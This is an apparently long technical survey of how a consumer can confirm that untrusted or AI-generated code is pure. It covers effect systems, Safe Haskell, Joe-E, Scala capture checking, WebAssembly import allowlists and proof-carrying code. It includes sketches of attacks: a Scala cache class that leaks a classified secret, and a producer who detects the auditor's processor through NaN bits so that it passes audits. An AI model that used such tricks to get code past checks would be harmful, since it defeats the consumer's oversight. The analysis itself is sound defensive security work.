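Lucassen's own language tracks effects on memory but not on networks. Its effects are allocating, reading and writing, each labeled with a region, which is a set of memory locations grouped by the programmer. Variable names wouldn't work as labels because several names can refer to the same location. Regions also let the compiler ignore harmless effects. If a function allocates memory in a region that nothing outside the function can reach, the compiler leaves that region out of the function's latent effect. The scratch table inside an order-total function therefore doesn't make the function impure.

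Some functions have effects that depend on the functions passed to them. For example, `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list, is pure if that function is pure and sends messages if that function does. The solution, effect polymorphism, takes its name from *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988). In the type of `map`, a variable `e` stands for whatever effect the passed function has when called, and applying `map` to that function has the same effect `e`. The same definition of `map` therefore works with both pure and impure functions.

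Newer languages have made the approach more convenient. *Koka* (Leijen, 2013) describes a language whose compiler can infer effects and where each function's type includes them. Lee, Starup and colleagues, who set out formal foundations for the language Flix, addressed a smaller inconvenience. A pure function should be usable wherever an impure one is allowed, but Flix's standard library contained explicit conversions to permit this. Their change to the type system made it possible to remove all of them.

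### Haskell and its safe mode

Haskell marks effects in the result type. A function that only totals orders has the type `[Order] -> Int`, and one that also contacts the metrics server has the type `[Order] -> IO Int`. Both functions are pure, but the second returns a computation that can have effects when the runtime system runs it. Wadler and Thiemann proved that types in this style can carry the same information as an effect system if the computation's type lists its effects.

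As Wadler and Thiemann point out, standard Haskell's `IO` type lumps all input and output together instead of listing each effect. That is enough to decide whether a function is pure, but a retailer who sees `IO Int` knows only that the function may interact with the outside world, not whether it reads the clock or deletes the customer database.

Ordinary Haskell also lets code hide effects from its type. The library function `unsafePerformIO` turns an `IO Int` into a plain `Int`, so a stranger could wrap the metrics call in it and submit a function of type `[Order] -> Int`. Safe Haskell, a mode of the GHC compiler, is meant to make the types reliable for untrusted code. A module in safe mode cannot import `unsafePerformIO` or the function that converts a value to any type without a check. It can call C functions only if it gives them `IO` types.

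Safe mode also forbids Template Haskell, a feature that runs parts of a program during compilation. Otherwise, when a consumer compiled a stranger's code to check it, the code could send its message before the check finished.

Many useful libraries cannot meet these rules. The `bytestring` library, for instance, handles raw memory internally but offers pure functions to its users. Its developers mark such modules `Trustworthy`, promising that nobody can use the exported functions to break the guarantees of safe mode. GHC lets safe modules import trustworthy ones without checking this promise. With the `-fpackage-trust` option, the person compiling must also declare the library's package trusted.

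With the trustworthy mark, the retailer has to trust the libraries a submitted function uses rather than the function itself. This is an improvement because the retailer can choose a few well-known libraries and use them for years. But the retailer must refuse the mark in submitted code. Otherwise, a stranger could submit a safe module along with a helper marked trustworthy, and put the metrics call in the helper.

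### Joe-E

A Java method can open a file without receiving anything from its caller, by calling `new File(name)`, a constructor in the standard library. It can also get a network connection from a static field that another class has set. The method's signature, which gives the types of its arguments and result, shows neither. Joe-E removes these routes, so a method can affect the world only through its arguments or the object it belongs to.

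| What Joe-E forbids | What the feature would allow |
|---|---|
| Native methods | Arbitrary machine code, which could do anything |
| Static fields that can change or that refer to changeable objects | Communication between any two parts of the program |
| Library methods that reach the outside world without a capability | Opening any file by name |
| Reflection that ignores `private` | Taking a capability out of the object that hides it |
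| Custom `finalize` methods, which run when Java discards an object | Reviving an object whose constructor had rejected it |
| `finally` blocks, and catching serious errors | Running code while an object is half updated |

A verifier checks these rules one source file at a time, without inferring anything, so programmers can predict which code will pass. Code that passes is still ordinary Java and works with the usual tools.

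With these features gone, Mettler and colleagues write, a method's signature can serve as a security policy. The method can reach only what its arguments lead to, plus new objects that it creates through permitted constructors and static methods. If its arguments and the object it belongs to are all immutable, the method cannot change any existing object or send anything over a connection. It also cannot read anything that could differ between two calls with equal arguments, because Joe-E keeps sources of nondeterminism away from the program. Such a method is therefore functionally pure, and a reader can establish this without looking at its body.

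In Joe-E, the retailer could ask for this method:

```
static long total(ImmutableArray<Order> orders)
```

`Order` has to implement Joe-E's `Immutable` interface. The verifier accepts that only if every field is final (it can't be reassigned) and holds either a plain value, such as a number, or another immutable object. A stranger who writes this method can't make it send the order count anywhere, because the method has no access to an object that can send data.

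The rule can reject harmless methods. Java arrays can be overwritten, so a method that takes an ordinary `Order[]` fails the test even if it only reads the array. Sălcianu and Rinard's analysis would accept such a method after examining its body. But rejecting ordinary arrays can also prevent harm. In the image viewer that Mettler and colleagues use as an example, the decoder receives an ordinary array of bytes. A malicious decoder could overwrite that array, leaving the viewer with a corrupted image if it used the array again. An immutable array would prevent this.

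Existing Java code seldom follows these rules, so Finifter and colleagues had to refactor the three programs they tried the method on: a library for AES encryption, an experimental voting machine and an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines. A typical AES implementation keeps its lookup tables in static arrays and takes the key and the message as byte arrays, all of which have to become immutable arrays. A voting machine normally updates a ballot object as the voter makes choices, so a pure method that stores or displays the ballot needs an immutable copy. After the refactoring, Finifter and colleagues could prove that the top-level methods of all three programs were pure.

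Purity lets a program test whether one function reverses another and rely on the result. For example, an encryption program can decrypt its own output and compare it with the original before deleting the original. If decryption is functionally pure, it will succeed again later with the same key, whereas an impure method might pass the test and then fail. A voting machine can test an encoded ballot the same way before confirming the vote.

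The weak point is Java's standard library. Someone has to decide which of its methods Joe-E code may call, and some of the dangers are obscure. For example, one constructor of `File` takes a directory and the name of a file inside it, but if the directory is `null`, Java treats the name as a full path and opens any file on the machine. Mettler and colleagues replaced this constructor with a wrapper that checks for `null`. They describe the process of choosing methods as a substantial weakness and accept that they may have allowed an unsafe one. A security review of a browser written in E, an older capability language, had found that E's list of permitted methods included several by mistake.

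The check also works only on source code. Java bytecode can do things that the Java language does not allow, so a retailer who receives a compiled file cannot rely on the producer's claim that it passed the Joe-E check. The retailer has to compile the code from source.

### Capture checking in Scala 3

Joe-E's types divide objects into immutable ones and all others. A reader who sees a mutable object in a signature knows to be careful, but has to consult the object's documentation to learn what it can do. Scala 3's capture checking is more specific, because a value's type lists the capabilities the value may retain.

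Joe-E's verifier establishes immutability before the program runs, so Odersky and colleagues understate what Joe-E does when they say that older capability languages, including Joe-E, rely exclusively on runtime mechanisms. Scala differs from Joe-E in that the type of a closure, a function that can use variables from the code around it, shows which capabilities the closure has captured from that code.

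The list is called a capture set, and it follows a caret after the ordinary type. If `f` is a file handle, then `Logger^{f}` is the type of a logger that can reach `f`. A plain `Logger` has an empty capture set and can reach no capability. Function types have a shorthand, which Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* sets out:

| Type | What the function may retain |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | No capabilities; Scala calls this function pure |
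| `A ->{f} B` | `f`, and nothing else |
| `A => B` | Any capabilities |

Suppose the retailer's program has a method `run` that accepts only a pure function from a list of orders to a number. A stranger submits two closures:

```
def run(op: List[Order] -> Long): Long = ...

run(list => total(list))
run(list => { f.write("called"); total(list) })
```

Assume that `total` itself is pure. The compiler accepts the first closure and rejects the second, for the following reasons:

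1. The type of `f` marks it as a capability.
2. The body of the second closure mentions `f`, so the compiler infers the type `List[Order] ->{f} Long`.
3. `run` requires `List[Order] -> Long`, which has an empty capture set.
4. A function can stand in for another only if the required capture set covers everything in its own. The empty set does not cover `f`, so the types don't match.

The stranger cannot get around this by hiding the file in another object. If the closure uses a logger `lg` of type `Logger^{f}`, its capture set is {lg}. The compiler checks what `lg` itself can reach, so {f} covers `lg` but the empty set does not.

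Capture sets also stop code from keeping a capability for later. A program might open a log file, pass it to a stranger's function, and close the file when the function returns. The function could return a closure that writes to the file, and the program might call the closure after the file is closed. The compiler prevents this because the closure's type would have to include the file's name, which has no meaning outside the block that opened the file. It also rejects storing the closure in a variable outside the block, for the same reason.

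Joe-E has to ban global objects that carry capabilities, because any method could use them without its type showing it. Scala can allow them. A closure that prints through a global `Console` object has that object's output in its capture set, so the compiler does not treat the closure as pure. Allowing global capabilities makes existing programs easier to convert, since programmers don't have to pass every capability from the start of the program down to the functions that need it.

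### What safe mode adds

Capture sets give no protection if code can tamper with them. Odersky and colleagues name three properties a language needs before a consumer can rely on its capture sets.

Capability safety means that code cannot forge a capability or remove one from the type of a value that needs it. If a stranger's code could use an unchecked cast to convert `List[Order] ->{f} Long` to `List[Order] -> Long`, it could pass the file-writing closure to `run` as if it were pure.

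Capability completeness means that every effect relevant to safety requires a capability, except those the system can contain at runtime, such as exceptions. If a library had a `send` function that needed no capability, a closure could call it and still have an empty capture set.

Local purity means that the type system can limit a particular computation to a given set of capabilities, including the empty set, without restricting effects in the rest of the program. In the example, `run` accepts only a pure function, even though the code around it writes files.

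Full Scala fails the first two requirements, because it has casts, reflection and a large library written before capture checking existed. Odersky and colleagues therefore compile untrusted code in safe mode, which imposes six restrictions:

1. The code cannot contain unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
2. It cannot use the `caps.unsafe` module, which holds operations that bypass capture checking.
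3. It cannot use the `@unchecked` annotation, which tells the compiler to skip a check.
4. It cannot use reflection at run time.
5. It must compile with capture checking and explicit nulls turned on, and the compiler must track all changes to mutable data.
6. It can use global objects and functions only if they are themselves implemented safely.

The first four stop code from removing entries from a capture set. The fifth ensures that the compiler records the entries in the first place, and the sixth deals with libraries. Safe mode doesn't restrict the methods of an object that the program passes in as an argument. The interface's designer must decide what those methods allow.

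### A container for classified data

The container that Odersky and colleagues use for sensitive data depends on local purity. Its type is `Classified[T]`, where `T` is the type of the contents. Suppose the retailer puts a list of orders with card numbers in one and asks an AI model for code that totals them. The code can use three methods:

- `map` takes a pure function, applies it to the contents and puts the result in a new container. Its argument has the type `T -> U`.
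- `aggregate` combines two containers into one that holds both values as a pair.
- `reveal` returns the contents, but only to code that holds a capability called `CanAccess`.

The model's code can call `orders.map(list => total(list))` to get a `Classified[Long]`. To subtract refunds held in a second container, it first calls `aggregate`, then passes `map` a function that works on the pair. The retailer's own code can open the final result because it holds `CanAccess`. The model's code has no `CanAccess`, and capability safety prevents it from making one.

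The type of `map` blocks the obvious attacks. A function that writes the card numbers to an open file has that file in its capture set, so the compiler rejects it. A function that tries to open a new file also fails, because the method for accessing the file system requires a capability. The function can't get a capability from its only argument either, because a list of orders contains none.

The container also needs some protection at run time. Printing an object in Scala calls its `toString` method, and an ordinary `toString` might include the card numbers, so the one in `Classified` always returns the same masked text. In the full system, a print command shows the real value on the user's screen and sends only the masked text back to the model. A function that fails could put a card number in its error message, so the system can place the failure value in a container too.

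Odersky and colleagues also let code send classified text to a second language model, for example to summarize a contract. The function that does this, `chat`, holds no capabilities, so the compiler treats it as pure and allows it inside `map`, even though it calls an outside service. If that service stored one request and used it to answer the next, the contents of a contract could appear in an unclassified answer. The types cannot rule this out, so whoever runs the service has to make sure that it keeps nothing from earlier requests.

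### The memoising cache

Programmers vouch for library code that breaks safe mode's restrictions by marking it `@assumeSafe`. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a `Memoized` class, which caches the results of a pure function in a hash table. Capture checking would normally track the table because it is mutable, but an annotation tells the compiler not to. The compiler then treats a `Memoized` object as retaining no capability, so a closure that uses one can count as pure.

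According to Odersky and colleagues, the programmer who writes the class must verify that the table holds only results of earlier calls and that the cached function is referentially transparent, meaning that a call can be replaced by its result without changing the program's behavior. The function's type does not guarantee referential transparency, because a Scala function that retains no capability may still be nondeterministic. Caching also causes problems when a function creates and returns a new memory cell on each call, as Lucassen's thesis describes. The cache would give the same cell to two callers, and each could then see the other's changes.

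The class is also generic, so its author has to vouch for functions and argument types that other people will write later. That is a problem if untrusted code can use it. Suppose `secret` is a container holding a string, and the stranger writes this:

```
class Key(val text: String):
  override def hashCode = 0
  override def equals(other: Any) = true

val cache = Memoized((k: Key) => k.text)
secret.map(s => cache(Key(s)))
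cache(Key("anything"))
```

A hash table uses the `hashCode` and `equals` methods of its keys to check whether a key already has an entry. The methods here make the table treat every `Key` as the same. The call to `map` stores the secret in the table. The last line then requests the text of a different key. The table matches that key to the existing entry, so the stranger receives the secret as an ordinary string.

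No published rule would make the compiler reject this code. The function passed to `map` uses only the cache, which officially retains nothing. Both stated conditions also seem to hold, since the table contains only earlier results and the function always returns the same text for the same key. The missing condition is that the function must return equal results for keys that `equals` treats as equal. A library author could enforce this by accepting only key types from the standard library, such as strings and numbers, or by preventing untrusted code from using `Memoized`.

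A stricter cache would still leak a little information through timing. Code outside the container could look up a guess and time the answer. An immediate answer would show that the function inside had already looked up the same thing.

Capture checking applied its rules correctly in this example, but the example shows how much can depend on a single annotation. A retailer can search for `@assumeSafe` and review each class that carries it, which is far less work than reading every submitted function. But the reviewer has to consider what a hostile caller could do with the class, as well as check that it works as a cache.

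### Which guarantees have proofs

The evidence behind these languages varies. Wadler and Thiemann prove that their effect rules are sound for a small language with memory operations, while Lucassen gives proof sketches. Mettler and colleagues give no formal semantics for Joe-E, on the grounds that its programs mean exactly what they mean in Java. They tested its verifier with more than 300 unit tests, including several for each restriction.

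Researchers have published computer-checked soundness proofs of the base type system for Scala's capture checking. Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides capability safety and local purity. So the existing proofs support the core rules' rejection of the file-writing closure, but they don't yet show that the six restrictions block every way around those rules. Scala's documentation also calls the checker highly experimental and unstable.

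Classes marked `@assumeSafe` would need their own proofs. Odersky and colleagues point to the RustBelt project, which did comparable work for Rust, where libraries also use unsafe code behind safe interfaces. Such a proof for `Memoized` would have to cover every key type a caller could supply, and it would fail on the stranger's `Key`.

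## Removing the ability to cause effects: WebAssembly with a fixed import list

Static analysers and type checkers read a function's code to determine what it might do. A consumer can skip that step by running the function where it can't reach any operation with a side effect. The retailer would then not need to know whether the order-total function tries to call `send`, because `send` would be unavailable. This requires a code format, such as WebAssembly, that gives a program no access to the outside world by default and lists every exception.

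### How WebAssembly confines a module

Engineers from the four major browser vendors designed WebAssembly so that web pages could run untrusted code at close to native speed (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly*, 2017). The W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2024) gives a module no ambient access to its environment, meaning access that a program gets merely by running there. An ordinary program on a laptop, for example, has ambient access to any file that its user can open. A WebAssembly module can do arithmetic and change its own memory, but it has no instruction for opening a file, sending a message or reading the clock. To do any of these, it must call a function that the host supplies and that the module declares in its list of imports.

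If the AI model compiled its order-total function with the metrics call still in it, the list might look like this:

```
(import "mashin" "get_input_len" (func (result i32)))
(import "mashin" "get_input"     (func (param i32)))
(import "mashin" "set_output"    (func (param i32 i32)))
(import "shop"   "send"          (func (param i32 i32)))
```

The first three functions come from McCann's design. `i32` is a 32-bit integer. The module calls `get_input_len` to learn the length of the order list, sets aside that much memory, and passes the address to `get_input`. The host copies the list there as text. After adding up the amounts, the module writes the total into its memory and passes the address and length to `set_output`. It passes a message to `send` in the same way.

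The runtime validates a module in a single pass over the code before running it. A module's functions are numbered, starting with the imports, and an ordinary call instruction contains the number of the function to call. If the module above defines six functions of its own, the imports and these six are numbered 0 to 9, and a call to function 12 fails validation.

The module's memory is one array of bytes, called linear memory. The runtime checks every read and write, and stops the module if an address is outside the array. The array is separate from the module's code, the record of calls in progress and the runtime's own data, so an attacker can't take over the host by overwriting a function's return address, a common attack on native programs. Haas and colleagues write that a malicious module can at worst corrupt its own data.

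### Capabilities, permission and authority

McCann traces the import list back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966), a paper on operating systems in which a process can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it. Miller developed the object-capability model in *Robust Composition* (2006). In this model, references between objects are the capabilities, so code can affect an object only if it already holds a reference to it or receives one. Joe-E and Scala apply this idea within a programming language. In WebAssembly, a module's imports are its capabilities, and the host decides which ones to supply.

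Miller also distinguished permission from authority, which *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined formally. Permission is what code can access directly, while authority is every effect it can cause, including through other code. An import list shows a module's permissions, but the module's authority depends on what the host functions do. If the host publishes its logs, for example, permission to call `log` can give a module authority to leak the retailer's order count.

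### The structural purity argument

McCann's central theorem, called structural purity, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A module can call only the functions it defines and the functions it imports.
2. Every function it imports is on the allowlist.
3. Every function on the allowlist is pure.
4. Therefore, every function the module can call is pure.

The conclusion follows by induction on call depth, the number of calls nested inside one another. A function that calls nothing can only do arithmetic and change the module's own memory, so it has no side effect. Suppose that no function whose calls nest at most *n* deep has a side effect. A function whose calls nest *n* + 1 deep can call only imports, which are pure, and functions covered by the assumption. Its remaining instructions affect only the module, so it has no side effect either.

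A function that calls itself forever has no finite call depth, but the argument still works if we count instructions instead. Each instruction either changes only the module's own state or calls a pure import, so none of them causes a side effect, however many run.

The theorem is best read as a proof that the module has no side effects. The induction doesn't show that the module terminates, because a loop can call terminating functions forever.

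The proof never refers to the module's instructions, which is its main advantage over static analysis. Even if a module contains an interpreter for another language and runs programs that arrive as text, those programs can call only what the module can call. For the same reason, the design rules out the five Erlang features that defeat static checkers.

### Calls that the import list does not show

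The premise that a module can call only its own functions and its imports is well supported. McCann cites a 2018 formalisation by Conrad Watt, who used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that WebAssembly is type-safe. The proof covers the specification, but actual runtimes can still have flaws. Even with a perfect runtime, a module can receive functions in some ways that don't appear in its import list.

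The most familiar case is the indirect call. A shop's program might have a different discount function for each kind of customer and choose between them as it runs. A WebAssembly module stores references to these functions in a table, and the instruction `call_indirect` picks one by its position. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function has the expected type, and stops the module if either check fails.

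McCann argues that indirect calls can't escape the allowlist because the induction already covers every function that can get into the table. The module can list its own functions and its imports there, and the host can add imported functions when it starts the module.

Haas and colleagues describe a case that this account omits. If a module exports its table, outside code can change the entries while the module is in use. A host that put `send` in the table would let the module send messages, even though the module doesn't import `send`.

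Modules can also import tables, memories and global variables. An imported table can contain any functions that other code has put in it. An imported memory may also belong to another module, in which case writing to it is a side effect that involves no function call. McCann's rule excludes both, because it requires every import to be on the allowlist and the allowlist contains only functions. A checker has to apply the rule to every import, because one that looked only at imported functions would accept a module that can write to another module's memory.

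Newer versions of WebAssembly add another route through function references. Version 2.0 lets functions pass these references as values, and version 3.0, which Rossberg (2025) announced, adds `call_ref`, which calls a function reference without using a table. If a host function returned a reference to `send`, the module could call it. The host functions in McCann's example module exchange only integers, so they can't pass on a reference. A consumer who extends the allowlist should add only functions that exchange only integers, and should make sure the host never writes to a module's table after starting it.

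### What belongs on the allowlist

McCann allows two kinds of host function. Data functions handle tasks such as processing text, doing arithmetic and reading the workflow's context. The other kind consists of ten functions that construct directives. McCann argues category by category that all these functions are pure, and relies on code review to confirm that each implementation is.

The paper's example module imports a `log` function that is neither kind. The checker puts it in a category called "pure logging", which isn't in the allowlist's definition. In McCann's pseudocode, `log` writes to the runtime's log, outside the module's memory, so it isn't pure by the paper's own standard either. A checker that followed the definitions would reject the example module.

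The function `set_output` also has its own category, but this is easier to defend because `set_output` sends data only to the caller, and every function has to return its result somehow.

The simplest repair is to remove `log` and have modules return any log messages as directives. The example module already uses `set_output` to return its main request, a directive to call another workflow. It imports none of the ten functions for constructing directives, so the directive has to be part of its output. A retailer could do the same with an allowlist of three short functions, two for input and one for output, which would be much less work to review than a library of text and data operations.

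McCann's design needs no special rule to exclude WASI, WebAssembly's standard interface to files, networks, clocks and random numbers. A module that imports WASI's `fd_write`, for instance, fails because `fd_write` isn't on the fixed import list.

The case for excluding WASI entirely is strongest for its first version, Preview 1. WASI's *Security* page explains that a Preview 1 module imports general functions such as `fd_read`, and that the runtime decides at startup which files those functions can reach. A module that can write only to a scratch file may therefore have the same import list as one that can overwrite the customer database.

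In Preview 2, files, networking, clocks and randomness are separate imports, so a checker could accept some and reject others. That would help a consumer who wanted to give a module limited access to files, but not one who requires functional purity, which rules out all four.

### The claim of zero false rejections

In a comparison with static analysis, McCann wrongly gives the design a false positive rate of zero, meaning that it never rejects a pure module. Consider the order-total function whose call to `send` is behind a condition that is never true. If the compiler leaves the call in place, the module still imports `send`, so the checker rejects it. The checker can also reject a pure module because a support library imports a function for printing error messages, even if the program never prints one.

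The figure is correct for the narrower question of whether all of a module's imports are on the allowlist. The checker can answer that without error because the file lists the imports. Whether the module will cause a side effect depends on its behaviour, so Rice's theorem, which McCann uses against static analysis, applies to this checker too.

In practice, these false rejections are easy to fix, because the checker can report the forbidden import and the producer can remove it. Checking imports also avoids many of the false rejections that other approaches produce. ReImInfer can reject a method because of how other code uses the same field, and Joe-E's purity test rejects any method that takes an ordinary Java array. Neither problem arises here, because the host gives the module its own copy of the order list, which the module can sort, overwrite or use to build a cache without changing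 anything outside.

### Determinism and endless loops

A module with no side effects can still give different results for the same input. McCann ran modules 40 times with repeated inputs and got identical output every time. This is weak evidence of determinism, because all the paper's measurements come from one type of processor, and WebAssembly permits some results to vary between processors.

The oldest example involves NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Many bit patterns represent NaN, and Haas and colleagues found that processors differ in which one they produce. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* explains that a module can see the bits by storing the value in memory or converting it to an integer, both ordinary instructions that need no import. The allowlist therefore doesn't affect whether modules can see the difference. McCann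 acknowledges that processors differ but mistakenly says the allowlist doesn't expose the difference to modules.

A dishonest producer could exploit this by making the order-total function divide zero by zero, examine the result, and return correct totals only on the kind of processor the auditor uses.

Wasmtime, the runtime in McCann's implementation, has settings that deal with most of the variation:

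| What can vary | Why it varies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bits of a NaN | Processors produce different patterns | Convert every NaN to one pattern, which slows floating-point arithmetic |
| Whether a request for more memory succeeds | The host may have none to spare | Reserve the maximum in advance, or reject modules that can ask for more |
| Results of "relaxed" vector instructions, new in version 3.0 | Each processor uses its fastest method | Turn the instructions off, or accept slower deterministic versions |
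| Values read from memory that several threads share | Another thread may be changing them | Turn threads off |
| Results of host functions | A function may read a clock or other changing data | Allow only deterministic functions |

Version 3.0 also defines a deterministic profile, a set of rules that runtimes can adopt to fix the results of NaN and relaxed vector operations. Rossberg writes that WebAssembly is then fully deterministic across those platforms. *Profiles*, part of the current WebAssembly specification, makes an exception for requests to enlarge a memory or table, which can still fail when resources run out. An auditor who wants to repeat a computation therefore needs both the profile and the remedy for memory growth.

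The instruction limit that McCann suggests for endless loops is known as fuel. Wasmtime can also interrupt a module through a mechanism called epochs, but recommends fuel where determinism matters. A module that runs out of fuel does so at the same point on every run, whereas a function with a time limit might finish on a fast server and fail on a slow one.

Fuel alone may not be enough. *Security model*, a page in the documentation of a WebAssembly runtime for Erlang, warns that fuel limits work, not time. A host function that waits forever for a reply uses no fuel. Neither does a module that executes the threads extension's `memory.atomic.wait` instruction with no time limit. The retailer can disable threads and keep the host functions short, but should still set a generous time limit in case something blocks.

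### What the approach costs

Checking an import list is much faster than analysing a program. McCann's check takes about 50 microseconds, including the work on the signed certificate, while the Java analysers took seconds or minutes on whole programs. The check needs only the compiled file, so the producer can keep the source code private, whereas Joe-E's verifier needs the source. The consumer also doesn't have to trust the compiler to preserve purity, because the checker examines the compiler's output.

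Each call also adds overhead. In McCann's tests, a call took 256 to 398 microseconds, which included creating a fresh instance of the module and converting its input and output to text. Without a cache of compiled modules, it took about 5.5 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible in a workflow that waits most of a second for a language model to reply. But a retailer who called such a module separately for each of a million orders would wait four to seven minutes even with the cache, so it would be better to pass the orders in batches.

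The biggest difficulty is getting code into WebAssembly. McCann's measurements of compiled modules are for Rust programs. For Python and JavaScript, McCann names Pyodide and wasm-bindgen as established tools. Pyodide is a Python interpreter that runs inside a JavaScript host and imports many functions from it, so it would not pass a short allowlist unchanged. wasm-bindgen connects WebAssembly modules to JavaScript but does not compile JavaScript. McCann reports no certified module in either language.

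McCann reports that no compiler to WebAssembly exists for Elixir, the language of the workflow system itself. Elixir functions therefore remain under the older check of module imports, which McCann considers inadequate against a hostile author. Moving everything to WebAssembly would mean rewriting about 37 workflow modules, totaling 17,000 lines of code, in another language.

Rewritten code also loses Elixir's standard library, including everyday functions for working with lists and text. McCann suggests either having the host supply replacements or compiling them into each module. Compiling them in makes the modules larger but is safer, because the functions are then confined with the rest of the module's code. Each function the host supplies has to be added to the allowlist, and someone has to establish that it is pure.

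## What a purity certificate contains and what it proves

A purity certificate is either a checkable proof or a signed statement. A retailer who relies on a proof needs a correct proof checker but doesn't need to know who wrote the proof, while one who relies on a signed statement has to trust the signer. McCann's purity certificate is a signed statement, although McCann calls part of it a proof.

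### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a scheme for code that applications install in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Code runs faster there, but it can also overwrite anything in memory. The application supplies machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the kernel's rules. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

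The consumer, in this case the kernel, starts by publishing a safety policy with three parts:

- a procedure that turns any submitted program into a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if the program is safe
- the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use
- a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each running process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word, each eight bytes long. A process can install code that works on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the entry in a register called `r0` before it calls the code. If `M[a]` stands for the value stored at address `a`, the main part of the precondition is:

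```
can_read(r0) and can_read(r0 + 8)
and (if M[r0] ≠ 0 then can_write(r0 + 8))
```

The submitted program adds one to the data if the tag allows it. The kernel builds the verification condition by working backwards from the last instruction. At each instruction, it records what must be true beforehand for that instruction and all later ones to be safe. The table is therefore easiest to read from the bottom up.

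| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| 1. `r1 = r0 + 8` | `can_read(r0 + 8)`, `can_read(r0 + 8 - 8)`, and if `M[r0 + 8 - 8] ≠ 0` then `can_write(r0 + 8)` |
| 2. `r0 = M[r0 + 8]` | `can_read(r0 + 8)`, `can_read(r1 - 8)`, and if `M[r1 - 8] ≠ 0` then `can_write(r1)` |
| 3. `r2 = M[r1 - 8]` | `can_read(r1 - 8)`, and if `M[r1 - 8] ≠ 0` then `can_write(r1)` |
| 4. `r0 = r0 + 1` | If `r2 ≠ 0` then `can_write(r1)` |
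| 5. If `r2 = 0`, go to 7 | If `r2 ≠ 0` then `can_write(r1)` |
| 6. `M[r1] = r0` | `can_write(r1)` |
| 7. Return | Nothing |

The producer has to prove the verification condition, which is that the precondition implies the top row whatever the registers and memory contain. The main step is to show that `r0 + 8 - 8` equals `r0`. Every requirement in the top row then matches part of the precondition.

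The kernel computes the verification condition itself rather than relying on the producer for it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains that the producer computes the condition in order to prove it, and the kernel recomputes it to check that the proof is about this code. The checker then confirms that each step of the proof applies a permitted rule and that the last step gives the condition. Necula and Lee's checker is about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof for this program.

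If someone alters the program on its way to the kernel, the verification condition usually changes, and the old proof no longer matches it. Some alterations, such as swapping two independent instructions, leave the condition unchanged, so the proof still works and the altered program is still safe. The scheme therefore needs no signature.

A retailer could use the same method to check purity. The policy would make "false" the condition before any call to an unapproved outside function, because nothing can make such a call safe. A function that always calls `send` would then have a condition that nobody can prove. But if the call runs only when `length(orders) < 0`, the condition becomes "if the length is negative, then false", which the producer can prove because lengths are never negative. Proof-carrying code can therefore accept a harmless function that an effect system or an import list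 would reject. Rice's theorem still applies, so no automatic prover can find a proof for every pure function.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and determine whether an application should receive it. Their policy lets a filter read only the packet and a small scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. All jumps must go forward, so a filter can't loop. This is close to a purity policy, since a filter that obeys it always finishes and changes no memory except its scratch memory.

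They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175 MHz DEC Alpha computer. The sizes below include the code, the proof and a table of symbols that the checker needs.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
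| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, thousands of times longer than the kernel took to check one. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones for the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. After 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the measured network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as the kernel spent checking its proof.

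None of these filters contains a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. For the order-total function, a useful invariant is that the current position in the list lies between zero and the list's length. Checking an invariant is routine. The checker confirms that it is true when the loop begins, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies every memory access in the loop is safe. Finding an invariant is much harder. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, but they had to write its invariant by hand. The certified routine was 1,610 bytes long and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They saw finding invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

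Necula's later paper suggests having the compiler produce the proof. Its example is an assembly-language function that adds up a list of integers, much like the order total. The policy requires the function to respect ML's data types, and the loop invariant states only the type of each register in use. A compiler for a typed language already has this information, so it could write the invariant into its output.

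### Making the checker smaller

The procedure that builds the verification condition is part of the trusted computing base. If its rule for instruction 6 left out `can_write(r1)`, the kernel would accept valid proofs for programs that overwrite its memory. Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel proposed in 2001, removes this procedure. The consumer instead defines in logic what each processor instruction does, and the producer proves a theorem directly about the program's machine code.

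*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes such a system, built for the Sparc processor. The theorem is that the program never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside a given range. The trusted part is fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system and 50,000 to 200,000 for various Java virtual machines. The paper cites a finding that early Java-enabled browsers had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, which is only a crude guide, the system would have about one security bug and the virtual machines between 17 and 67.

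Most of the trusted lines, 1,865 of them, state the theorem rather than implement the checker, and more than half of those describe what the processor's instructions do. Appel and colleagues stress that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem. A retailer with a perfect checker would face the same problem if the policy's definition of purity left out network messages.

### Other kinds of evidence

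In abstraction-carrying code, the producer runs a static analysis and sends the finished result as evidence, instead of a full logical proof. For example, a consumer who received ReImInfer's final labels could confirm in one pass that they break no rule, without repeating the passes that produced them.

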